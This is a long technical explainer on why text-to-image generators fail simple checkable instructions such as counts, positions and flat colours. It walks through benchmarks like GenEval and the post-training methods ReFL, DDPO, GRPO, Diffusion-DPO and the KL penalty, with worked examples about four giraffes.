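# Can post-training make image generators follow simple instructions?

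## Simple instructions and how image generators are built and tested

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Examples include OpenAI's DALL-E and GPT-Image, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. These systems can produce an elaborate picture of a city at night, yet several have failed at requests that take a few seconds in any drawing program. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Can’t Make a Simple White Background* (2024) reported that neither DALL-E nor Midjourney could produce a plain white image. Cody Nash, the data scientist who first pointed out the problem, also asked for a completely black background, and the generators added abstract shapes and textures. In *Exploring the AI Obedience* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for a canvas with the left 31.5% in one flat red and the other 68.5%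 in black, but the model gave each colour half the canvas.

Developers try to correct such errors by further training a generator that can already produce images. This may not work, because they usually have other aims for the extra training too, mainly to make pictures that people like, and a more attractive picture can still show five cups when the prompt specified four.

### What counts as a simple instruction

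A simple deterministic instruction is a request whose fulfilment anyone can check objectively, such as "four cups", "the dog left of the car" or "a plain red image". "A cosy kitchen" does not qualify, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a picture shows one. Many real prompts mix the two kinds of request, as in "four cups on a cosy kitchen table", where the number is checkable and the cosiness is a matter of taste. "Deterministic" describes the check, not necessarily the picture. Many different pictures show four cups, but only one arrangement of pixels is a flat image in a given colour code, so some of these instructions allow far more variation than others.

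Ordinary code can check images if they are simple enough. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han et al., 2026) introduces VVRBench, a set of 10,000 prompts about coloured circles, squares and triangles. To check "left of", a short function finds the average horizontal position of each group of shapes, subtracts one from the other, and passes the image if the difference exceeds a fixed margin. An image succeeds only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. Each requirement is simple, but a prompt can combine many of them. In September 2026, GPT-Image-2 solved 87% of the tasks, while FLUX.2-dev, the best tested generator with downloadable weights, solved 19%.

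### How a generator turns noise into a picture

Two closely related methods, diffusion and flow matching, now dominate image generation, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026). Both train a network to undo noise.

In diffusion, training starts from a real picture with a caption. A program mixes random noise into the picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, write the picture after *t* steps of noising as

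x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from almost 1 towards 0 over a thousand or so steps. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

Flow matching replaces this schedule with a straight line between picture and noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the mixture as x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1, where x_0 is the picture, x_1 is pure noise and *t* runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction along the line, x_1 − x_0, by minimising the squared error. Generation starts at t = 1 and follows the learned direction back to t = 0, which takes 40 steps by default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The starting noise is usually the only source of randomness, so repeating a prompt with the same noise gives the same picture, and changing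 the noise gives a different one.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that converts words into lists of numbers for the image network to use at every step. Developers strengthen its influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, or with a "negative prompt" that lists unwanted things. The generator then exaggerates the difference:

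guided prediction = p_neg + w · (p_pos − p_neg)

Here p_pos is the prediction with the prompt, p_neg is the other prediction, and *w* is a weight, which Lin and colleagues set at 7.5. No step in this procedure counts cups or measures where a border falls. Any skill a generator has at these tasks comes from regularities it learned between captions and pictures.

Most of that learning happens in pretraining, the first phase, on a large collection of captioned images. Post-training is any later training that aims to change how the generator behaves, and the base model is the generator before the post-training under discussion. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning on a mixture of open and proprietary data, training on pairs of better and worse images (DPO), and reinforcement learning (GRPO), in which reward models score the generator's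 own pictures. The text encoder in that system stays fixed throughout, so post-training can change how the image network uses the encoder's representation of a phrase like "the left 31.5%", but not the representation itself.

A single post-training phase usually has to serve several purposes. *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists human preferences, prompt adherence and aesthetic quality as its targets. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the model's developers chose fine-tuning images that were "clear, rich in detail, bright, and photorealistic". A flat red rectangle is clear and perhaps bright, but it isn't rich in detail or photorealistic.

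### The paradox of simplicity

Li, Liu and colleagues call the contrast between elaborate scenes and failed plain ones the "Paradox of Simplicity". To describe it they grade instructions by how strictly they fix the output, on a scale of what they call obedience. Level 0 is a picture unrelated to the prompt. The five levels above it are:

- **Level 1, semantic:** the picture shows the right general subject.
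- **Level 2, relational:** colours, positions and other properties attach to the right objects. A typical failure swaps the colours of two objects or reverses left and right.
- **Level 3, constraint:** the picture leaves out whatever the prompt rules out, including decoration that nobody requested.
- **Level 4, instructional:** every pixel has the stated value, so faint noise in a flat colour already counts as a failure.
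- **Level 5, systemic:** the picture follows coordinates or a blueprint exactly. A shape centred at (120, 120) fails if the prompt put it at (100, 100).

This scale is ordered by strictness, with counts and relative positions at Level 2 and a plain red image at Level 4. The paper doesn't test whether a generator has to master one level before it can manage the next. There is little reason to expect that it does, because painting a canvas black seems easier than placing six animals correctly.

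The paper's evidence about causes comes from three case studies on Qwen-Image. In the first, the researchers asked for a uniform image in the colour #9966CC, then added "strictly no shadows, no gradients, and no metallic textures", and in another version forbade cloud patterns and water ripples. The gradients stayed, and ripples appeared even though the prompt had forbidden them. The paper prints these prohibitions as part of the main prompt, not as a separate negative prompt. Guidance pushes a picture towards whatever the encoder extracts from the main prompt, so one would expect ripples if the encoder registers "ripples" more strongly than "no". A bias towards beauty would not explain why the forbidden ripples appeared.

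The second case study added a description to the colour code: the typical colour of a rusted iron plate, the colour of a fresh potato, or a random colour with no counterpart in the world. The researchers report that the result was most accurate with rusted iron and drifted in the other versions, and they conclude that exact values drift towards familiar things. This is hard to accept as it stands, because they treat rusted iron as matching the code, but the code in their base prompt, #9966CC, is a medium purple.

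The third is the 31.5% split, from a test in which Qwen-Image received three prompts for two blocks of colour, divided at 50%, 31.5% and 33.3%, the last described as a common photographic composition. The researchers found that the model produced a symmetrical layout when asked for 31.5%, which they attributed to "aesthetic inertia". They saw similar failures in Seedream 5.0, a commercial generator from ByteDance. A request for 13% blue and 87% red tended to produce equal halves, a 20-pixel white border came out uneven or glowing, and a request for exactly ten small dots could produce fifteen or more. GPT-Image-2 had fewer such problems in preliminary tests.

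These are a handful of illustrative pictures, without a count of how often each failure occurs. More importantly, Li, Liu and colleagues offer "aesthetic bias" as the explanation for the failures but did not measure it. They did not compare Qwen-Image before and after its training on attractive images, or vary how attractive the training images were. Other causes could also explain the failures. Most captions of split images may describe equal halves, and the researchers note that exact colour codes are scarce in training data. A generator that has rarely seen "31.5%" or "#9966CC" with a matching picture could fail on both without any bias towards attractive images.

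### How researchers score success

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is the most widely used test of counts, colours and positions. It relies on an object detector, a network that finds and outlines objects in an image. The test's 553 prompts come from templates filled with 80 everyday object types and 11 basic colours.

| Category | Prompts | Example | What the image must show |
|---|---|---|---|
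| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | the object |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bench and a bear | both objects |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four giraffes | exactly the stated number, always two, three or four |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red car | the object in the stated colour |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a bench left of a bear | both objects, far enough apart in the stated direction |
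| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign | each object in its own colour |

The program counts an object as present when the detector's confidence is above 0.3. For counting, it raises the threshold to 0.9 because the detector otherwise reports too many low-confidence duplicates. It judges position by comparing the centres of the boxes around the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart so that overlapping objects do not pass. For colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey, and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose among the candidate colours. Each image is marked right or wrong, with no partial credit, and the overall score is the average of the six category scores.

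To check GenEval against human judgement, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. GenEval matched the annotators 83% of the time, while annotators matched each other 88% of the time. On images where all the annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. That is good enough for comparing generators, but the detector is less reliable in some cases, such as overlapping objects of the same kind, and these weaknesses matter more when a generator is trained against it.

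GenEval's overall score can mislead because the easy categories raise it. In the 2023 tests, the best generator, IF-XL, got 61% of images right overall, but no generator exceeded 15% on position. The counting and position scores are a better measure of how well generators follow simple instructions, though GenEval tests counting only up to four objects.

*T2I-CompBench* covers more varied language. The original version, by Huang, Sun and colleagues, has 6,000 prompts and no counting category. For a prompt like "a green bench and a red car", it gives a question-answering model two questions, "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and multiplies the probabilities of "yes". For "left of", it uses a detector to check that the first object's centre is to the left of the second's, that the horizontal gap is larger than the vertical one, and that the two boxes hardly overlap. *T2I-CompBench++*, by Huang,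 Duan and colleagues (2023), extends the set to 8,000 prompts, with counts from one to eight and relations in depth such as "in front of". Because the colour, shape and texture scores are products of probabilities, a score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the images were right.

Violin, the benchmark that Li, Liu and colleagues built for their Level 4, compares an image with the exact image requested. For a flat colour it averages five errors, two for the distance from the target colour and three for unevenness within the picture. The unevenness measures are straightforward, but the colour distances are less so because the prompts use everyday names and the targets come from a standard colour chart, in which "red" is (185, 40, 66) in red, green and blue values. If a generator produces a perfectly flat (255, 0, 0) for "pure red", which most people would call correct, it is about 104 units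 off on a scale where the greatest possible distance is about 442.

These tests don't measure whether a picture is attractive, so researchers use separate scores for that. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates the image without seeing the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so it can't measure whether the picture has the right number of cups. Preference models such as ImageReward and PickScore do receive the prompt, and they are trained on people's choices between images. Ghosh and colleagues object that these models combine beauty, realism and fidelity to the text into a single number. A higher score therefore doesn't show which of the three improved. Liu and colleagues deal with this by reporting GenEval accuracy alongside aesthetic and preference scores from a different set of prompts, so readers can see whether accuracy and the other scores move in opposite directions.

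### Two diagnoses

There are two rival accounts of why a generator gets a simple instruction wrong, and they lead to different expectations about post-training.

One explanation for why image generators fail at simple instructions is that they lack the ability to follow them. The clearest example is Stable Diffusion, which up to version 2.1 could not produce solid black or white backgrounds because its images had medium brightness whatever the prompt. Lin and colleagues traced this to the noise schedule used in training. The last noising step should have erased the image, but about 7% of it remained (√ᾱ_t was 0.068 instead of 0). The network could infer the image's average brightness from this remnant and learned to copy it. When generating, the network starts from pure noise, whose average is always in the middle of the range, so the resulting image has medium brightness. The researchers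 corrected the schedule and the sampling procedure, trained version 2.1 for another 50,000 steps, and trained an unaltered copy on the same data. Only the corrected model produced solid black and plain white backgrounds. Both models had the same training images, so a difference in learned preferences cannot explain the result.

This flaw does not carry over directly to newer systems that use flow matching, where the mixture at t = 1 is pure noise by construction. A leak of this kind therefore cannot explain Qwen-Image's gradients, but newer systems may have related weaknesses. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that existing diffusion models produced too few very dark and very bright samples in experiments on artificial data where every brightness level was equally common.

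The other explanation is that the generator can follow simple instructions but its training favours something else. Qwen-Image's criteria for fine-tuning images suggest this, as does *Position* (2025), a paper on how aesthetic training narrows artistic expression. It reports that generators override explicit instructions to produce conventionally beautiful images, and that reward models give lower scores to images that follow the instructions. Its examples concern unconventional styles, so it is only indirect evidence about counts and positions. *RAISE* (2026) is more direct evidence. This method checks a picture against the prompt's requirements and refines it without further training the generator, and it scores 0.94 on GenEval. The generator must therefore be able to produce correct pictures, at least with help, although the outside checker supplies some of the skill.

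A direct way to tell the two apart is to generate many images from the base model for the same prompt and check whether any are right. If none are, there are no correct images to reward, and the generator probably needs correct examples or a different design. If a fair share are right, changing what training rewards may be enough. The result can differ between instructions for the same model. Liu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before any reinforcement learning. It drew the right number of objects in 50% of its images for GenEval's counting prompts and the right arrangement in 24% for the position prompts. When asked for five or six objects, it drew the right number 13% of the time.

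## How reward models and preference optimisation change a generator

If a base model sometimes draws four giraffes when asked to, post-training can try to make it do so more often. Developers need a way to rank the model's images and a procedure that uses the ranking to adjust the network's weights. The ranking can come from people's taste or from an automatic check of the prompt's requirements, and most of the procedures below work with either.

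### Learning a reward from people's choices

People compare two similar pictures more reliably than they mark each one on a fixed scale, so preference rewards start from comparisons. A scoring network f takes a prompt T and an image x and returns one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers image A to image B:

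P(A preferred to B) = σ(f(T, A) − f(T, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(f(T, x_winner) − f(T, x_loser))

The loss is 0.13 when the network scores the person's choice 2 points above the other image, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. Each update raises the chosen image's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs that the network ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged, and no particular score marks an image as correct.

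*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this loss to prompts written by real users. Annotators ranked four to nine images for each prompt. A ranking of k images contains up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 comparisons. The scoring network extends BLIP, a model that links images and text. It merges image and prompt features and reduces them to one number.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected choices from users of a web app instead of paid annotators. A user typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie, after which the app replaced the rejected image with a new one. The resulting model, PickScore, learned from 583,747 examples. It uses CLIP's two encoders, one for text and one for images, each of which outputs a list of numbers:

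score = (text encoding · image encoding) × a learned constant

The training formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different notation, except that it also gives ties a target probability of 50%, which pulls the two scores together.

HPS also builds on CLIP. *Human Preference Score* (2023) introduced it and defines the score as 100 times the cosine of the angle between the encodings of the prompt and the image. Wu, Hao and colleagues trained the second version, described in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), on 645,090 comparisons by 57 contractors. *HPSv3* followed in 2025.

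Researchers still use these models and their data in 2026. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the choices recorded in Pick-a-Pic to fit rewards to individual users. In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues use HPS v2.1 instead of human raters to choose the better image in each new training pair.

### Why one number mixes beauty with fidelity

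The training data record which image won each comparison but not why. Suppose a prompt asks for four cups, and a scoring network has learned to add 0.5 for better lighting and subtract 0.3 for a fifth cup. A better-lit picture with five cups then beats a plain one with four by 0.2, and a generator trained on this score becomes more likely to draw five cups.

The trade-off between image quality and prompt match depends partly on the instructions to annotators. Wu and colleagues told theirs to rank the more attractive, better-made image first, even if the other matched the prompt better. For the prompt "a cat with two horns on its head", their guide ranks a clean picture with elf ears instead of horns above a blurry, distorted one. Annotators were to decide by prompt match only when the images were about equally appealing.

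The ImageReward guide is less one-sided. It treats a wrong number as a mismatch with the text, for example several girls where the prompt asked for one. For most tasks, though, it ranks fidelity (whether objects look realistic, attractive and free of errors) above the match with the text. An image that clearly matches the text better can still rank higher if it is only slightly worse in other respects. Annotators also rated each image's match with the text separately, but the reward model learned only from the final ranking.

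We can get some idea of what people's choices reflect by comparing how well different scorers predict them. The first two columns come from Wu and colleagues and the third from Kirstain and colleagues.

| Scorer | ImageReward test pairs | HPS v2 test pairs | Pick-a-Pic test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 56.8% (with ties) |
| CLIP, match with the text | 57.1% | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor, no prompt | 57.4% | 76.8% | 56.8% |
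| ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| PickScore | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | – |
| Another person | 65.3% | 78.1% | 68.0% |

The aesthetic predictor does not see the prompt, yet it correctly predicts 76.8% of people's choices in the HPS v2 data, almost as many as another person does. This is partly because the images come from nine generators of very unequal quality, so general picture quality decides many of the choices. The predictor gets only 57.4% right on the ImageReward test set, where all the images come from Stable Diffusion. On Pick-a-Pic, where people judged pictures for prompts they had written themselves, it does no better than chance.

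A preference reward can therefore measure more than beauty. The balance between beauty and prompt-following depends on which images people compared and what they were told to value. Even so, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes when those images followed the prompt less closely.

### Rewards that check the requirement

A checked reward avoids the mixture by testing only the stated requirement. For counting, Liu and colleagues used this rule in Flow-GRPO:

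r = 1 − |N_generated − N_requested| / N_requested

An object detector counts the objects in the image to give N_generated. For "four giraffes", a picture with four scores 1, one with three or five scores 0.75, and one with six scores 0.5. GenEval marks every wrong count as a failure, but partial credit helps training because an image with five giraffes scores higher than one with nine. The rule also penalises the same mistake more when the requested number is small. One extra object lowers the reward by 0.25 when the prompt asks for four and by 0.5 when it asks for two.

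For positions and colours, an image earns part of the reward if it has the right number of objects, and the rest if the position or colour is also right. For written text, the number of single-character corrections needed is divided by the length of the requested text, and the result is subtracted from 1 to give the reward, which is never less than 0. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" would earn 0.75.

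Unlike a preference score, a counting reward of 1 has a fixed meaning: the picture contains the requested number of objects, at least when the detector is right. But the reward ignores everything else about the picture, so a badly drawn image of four giraffes gets the same reward as a well-drawn one if the detector recognises all four.

Many requirements have no ready-made detector, but a model that describes images can be used instead. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used a vision-language model, LLaVA, to write a short description of each image, and rewarded the image according to how closely the description matched the prompt. This works for almost any prompt, but it covers only the details that LLaVA happens to mention. If the description is "giraffes on a plain", the reward can't distinguish an image of four giraffes from an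 image of five.

### Sending the reward back through the generator

The most direct way to use a reward model is to treat it as one more layer on top of the generator. Both are neural networks, so calculus gives the effect of each weight in the generator on the final score:

change in reward per change in weight = (change in reward per change in image) × (change in image per change in weight)

The training program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that raises the score. Each image provides detailed guidance because the calculation shows which pixel changes would have raised the score.

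The calculation becomes expensive because a generator applies its network dozens of times to make one picture. Tracing the effect through all of those steps takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable, as *DPOK* (2023) points out. Xu and colleagues got round this with an algorithm they called ReFL. They looked at how ImageReward scores developed over 40 denoising steps and found that the scores said little about the final result during the first 15 steps, but separated good images from bad ones after about 30. ReFL therefore works as follows:

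1. It denoises the image up to a random point between steps 30 and 40 without tracing any effects.
2. It takes one more step and traces the effects of that step.
3. It predicts the finished picture directly from there and scores it with ImageReward.
4. It adjusts the weights to raise the score.

The algorithm alternates these updates with ordinary training on captioned images, which keeps the generator from fitting the reward model too closely. Training became unstable and gave bad results when the researchers traced only the last step instead of a random late one.

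This procedure seems better suited to improving texture than to correcting the number of objects. Wu and colleagues observed that the starting noise strongly influences a picture's layout, so the number of giraffes is probably fixed well before step 30. All the steps share the same weights, so an update for a late step can affect earlier ones, but the reward doesn't measure that effect directly.

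Back-propagation also needs a reward that changes smoothly with the image. A count is a whole number that usually stays the same when the pixels change slightly, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and training on the counting rule requires another procedure. DRaFT and AlignProp, both from 2023, are other early examples of back-propagation from a smooth reward. The approach is still in use, and Lu and colleagues list direct reward optimisation alongside reinforcement learning among recent methods.

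### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning can use any reward, because it needs only a score for each finished image. The generator makes some images, a program scores them, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This is difficult with diffusion models because it is hard to calculate how likely the model was to produce a particular image.

Black and colleagues solved this by treating every denoising step as a separate decision, in a method they called DDPO. At step t the generator has the prompt c and a noisy picture x_t, and its decision is the slightly cleaner picture x_(t−1). The sampler they used draws that picture from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction μ, with a fixed spread σ_t. The probability of a single step is therefore easy to calculate:

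log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) = −‖x_(t−1) − μ‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

The reward r arrives only when the picture x_0 is finished. DDPO changes the weights in the direction

average over images of Σ_t ∇ log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) · r(x_0, c)

where ∇ is the direction in weight space that makes the step more probable. Every step on the way to an image gets a push in proportion to the image's final reward. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it can come from a detector, a person or even a file size.

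Black and colleagues tried file size as one of the rewards for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Rewarding small files led the model to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left, while rewarding large files led it to add fine noise and sharp edges. Both changes moved file size in the rewarded direction, which shows how literally this kind of training optimises its reward.

In another experiment, the researchers used the LLaVA reward on prompts about animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The pictures matched the prompts much better after training, and the improvement extended to animals and objects outside the training set. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoonish, which the researchers hadn't aimed for. They suggested that animals doing everyday activities appear mostly as cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

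The base model had never succeeded at some of the prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The researchers note that training on this prompt alone would probably not have improved the results, because there would have been no reward to learn from. The results improved because the model was learning from other prompts at the same time. Reinforcement learning can therefore work for an instruction the model has never followed correctly, provided that the model sometimes succeeds at related instructions.

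DPOK, from the same year, combines a similar method with a penalty for moving away from the base model. In 2026, DDPO serves partly as a standard comparison. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it that way, and reports that memory limited the calculation to at most two denoising steps per image.

### GRPO and the four giraffes

PickScores are around 22 for good and bad images alike, so DDPO, which multiplies by the raw score, reinforces every sampled path almost equally. Training works better when the reward is measured relative to the generator's usual score. The reinforcement learning method PPO often trains a second network to estimate that usual score. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) explains that GRPO, first used for language models, compares several outputs for the same prompt instead of using a second network.

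For each prompt the generator makes a group of images with rewards R_1 to R_G. The advantage of image i is

A_i = (R_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the prompt is "four giraffes" and the group has four images. The table shows each image's reward under the counting rule and a made-up score from a preference model that rates all four almost equally.

| Giraffes in the image | Counting reward | Advantage | Preference score | Advantage |
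|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +1.41 | 22.31 | +1.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 22.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 22.30 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −1.41 | 22.29 | −1.41 |

The counting rewards average 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.177, and the preference scores average 22.30 with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so a lead of 0.01 in preference score, which might reflect a slightly nicer sky, counts as much as two surplus giraffes. The preference model happens to rank the images correctly in this example, but if the six-giraffe picture had the nicer sky and scored 22.31, it would receive the +1.41.

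*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". It shows that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the closer the scores are, the more training amplifies whatever separates them, including the reward model's errors. The paper instead scores each image by the share of pairwise comparisons it wins. The counting rule is less exposed to this problem because the scores of two images for "four giraffes" differ by at least 0.25 unless their counts are equally far off.

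Normalisation also means that the generator learns only from differences between images in a group. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes. If every image has five, every reward equals the average and the generator learns nothing from the group. If three images have three giraffes and one has six, the three-giraffe images each get a normalised reward of +0.58, so training makes a wrong answer more likely because it is the best in the group. This can still be useful as a step towards four.

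Training strongly reinforces a rare success. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24 images. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and only one image in the group has four, that image gets an advantage of +4.8 and the other 23 get −0.21 each.

### The clipped objective

Making images is slow, so developers want to use each group for more than one update. After the first update, however, the generator is no longer the one that made the images. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio

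ρ = p_new(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) / p_old(x_(t−1) | x_t, c)

which is above 1 if the updated generator is more likely to take the same step than the old one. The objective, averaged over all images and steps, is

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

where "clip" holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the last term is the KL penalty. Take the correct giraffe picture, with A = +1.41, and set ε to 0.2 for illustration. Training gains by making the picture's steps more probable until they are 1.2 times as probable as before, and after that a further increase brings no gain. For the six-giraffe picture, with A = −1.41, the gain stops once its steps are 0.8 times as probable. If an update accidentally moves a probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the push to correct it remains. Clipping limits how far the generator moves on the evidence of one group, but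 it doesn't make the advantages themselves any more accurate.

Standard GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) points out that the early steps, which determine the overall structure, therefore get the same credit as the late ones, which refine details. When an image shows the wrong number of objects, training also changes late steps that probably had little to do with the error. Several newer methods try to assign credit more precisely. For example, TreeGRPO splits one denoising path into several at a chosen step and compares the resulting images, so any difference in reward must come from what happened after the split. The survey counts more than 200 papers on GRPO for generation models since mid-2025.

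### Making a deterministic sampler random

GRPO doesn't work directly with flow-matching models because their usual sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), in which each noisy picture leads to exactly one next picture. Calculating the ratio ρ requires the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation when the process is deterministic. Training also has to explore different paths to find better ones, but with an ODE the starting noise determines the whole path.

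Liu and colleagues replaced the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at every step. Noise alone would spoil the pictures, so the equation also contains a correction. With v for the direction that the network predicts, one step is

x_next = x_t + [v + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t) · v)] · Δt + σ_t · √|Δt| · ε

In this formula, ε is random noise and σ_t sets its strength. Without the terms that contain σ_t, the step is the ordinary one, x_t + v · Δt. The expression x_t + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the pure noise x_1 in the mixture, because substituting x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1 and v = x_1 − x_0 leaves only x_1. Time runs from 1 down to 0 during generation, so Δt is negative and the correction removes a little of the estimated noise, while the last term adds new noise.

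Liu and colleagues prove that the two effects balance, so at every moment the noisy pictures have the same distribution as under the ODE, although each path is now random. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution, as in DDPO, so its probability is easy to calculate.

The proof applies to a continuous process, but a real sampler takes a limited number of steps. With 40 steps, the researchers couldn't see a difference between images from the two samplers, but with 10, colours drifted and details blurred. They still trained with 10 steps, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The lower quality did little harm because GRPO compares images that all have the same defects. After training, the model uses 40 steps again.

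In tests on written text, too little noise slowed learning because the images in a group were too similar. Too much noise ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

### The KL penalty

A generator trained only to raise a reward may lose other abilities. The counting rule, for example, doesn't reward the generator for keeping giraffes lifelike. The KL penalty lowers the generator's score for differing from the base model. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

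*DPOK* states the goal as a small divergence between the finished images of the two models. That is hard to calculate, but the paper proves that it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, so a developer can penalise the sum instead. In Flow-GRPO each of these has a simple form. Both models draw the next picture from normal distributions with the same spread, and only the centres differ:

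KL at one step = ‖centre_new − centre_base‖² / (2σ_t² · |Δt|)

The penalty equals a weight times ‖v_new − v_base‖², the squared difference between the directions that the trained model and the base model predict. It is zero if the two models predict the same directions. Because the difference is squared, one large change adds more to the penalty than several small changes with the same total.

The factor β sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. Liu and colleagues used 0.04 for counting, positions and text, and 0.01 for PickScore. They found that with a suitable β, the model kept its image quality and reached nearly the same reward as without the penalty, though it took longer. The penalty therefore does more than early stopping would.

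The formula measures only the distance from the base model, so it does not distinguish a change that ruins a texture from one that removes an extra giraffe. It heavily penalises any correction that requires very different predictions from the base model's, even if that correction is exactly what is needed to match the prompt. This limits how far a reward can shift the generator.

### Training directly on winners and losers

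Diffusion-DPO, published in 2024, trains a generator on a fixed set of prompts, each with a winning and a losing image, without a reward model or newly generated images. It aims to make the winner more probable and the loser less probable than they are under the base model. Because the probability of a whole image is hard to calculate, the method uses denoising error as a substitute. Roughly, the better a generator is at removing noise from an image, the more likely it is to produce that image.

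For each image, a program adds random noise ε and compares two networks, the one in training and a frozen copy of the base model. Lu and colleagues write the comparison as

s(x) = ‖ε − ε_new(x_t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_base(x_t, c)‖²

The first term is the new network's error in predicting the noise, and the second is the base model's error on the same noisy picture. A negative s means that training has made the network better at this image. Some images are easier to denoise than others, and subtracting the base model's error allows for that. The loss is

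loss = −log σ(−β · (s(x^w) − s(x^l)))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with −β · s(x) in place of a reward model's score. Training lowers the loss by making s smaller for the winner than for the loser.

Suppose the base model's error is 0.20 on both images. At the start the two networks are identical, so both values of s are zero and the loss is 0.69. Later the new network's error is 0.18 on the winner and 0.21 on the loser, so s is −0.02 for the winner and +0.01 for the loser. With a β of 50, chosen for easy arithmetic, the loss is −log σ(1.5), or about 0.20. But errors of 0.21 on the winner and 0.24 on the loser would give the same loss, because the difference between the two values of s would still be −0.03. The network would then be worse at both images than when it started, so a falling loss doesn't prove that correct pictures have become more likely.

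The factor β works much like the one in the KL penalty. When it is large, a small gap between winner and loser brings the loss close to zero, so training moves the network little further from the base model. When it is small, the network has to move much further to reach the same loss. In a version of DPO that Liu and colleagues tested with freshly generated images, very small values of β made training collapse.

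To adapt DPO to flow-matching models, developers usually just replace the noise prediction with the predicted direction. Lu and colleagues argue that this overlooks the link between each picture and its starting noise. A flow model turns each starting noise into a particular picture along a nearly straight path, but standard datasets keep only the picture, so training mixes it with unrelated noise. Their method, PNAPO, stores the original noise with each winner and loser and takes the noisy pictures from the straight line between that noise and the finished picture. It also adjusts β to the size of the score gap and the stage of training. PNAPO dates from 2026, so work on DPO with fixed data continues alongside GRPO. One attraction of fixed data is that developers can generate the images once and reuse them, which saves computation.

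The DPO formula doesn't specify what makes an image the winner. A person can choose it for its looks, a preference model can do the same automatically, or a detector can pick the picture with four giraffes over the one with five. For their comparison, Liu and colleagues paired the images with the highest and lowest reward in each group. The two pictures in a pair usually differ in much more than the number of giraffes, and the loss applies to all of these differences, so if the correct picture also has a brighter sky, the network learns from the sky as well.

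## What a reward can and cannot change in principle

When the objective includes a KL penalty, one can calculate what model perfect training would produce. That model depends on how often the base model already produces each image and on how the reward scores it.

### The best possible outcome of training

Take a single prompt. Let p_base(x) be the probability that the base model produces image x, p(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model:

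J(p) = Σ p(x) · r(x) − β · Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / p_base(x))

Both sums run over all possible images. Now multiply every old probability by exp(r/β) and call the result p_best:

p_best(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

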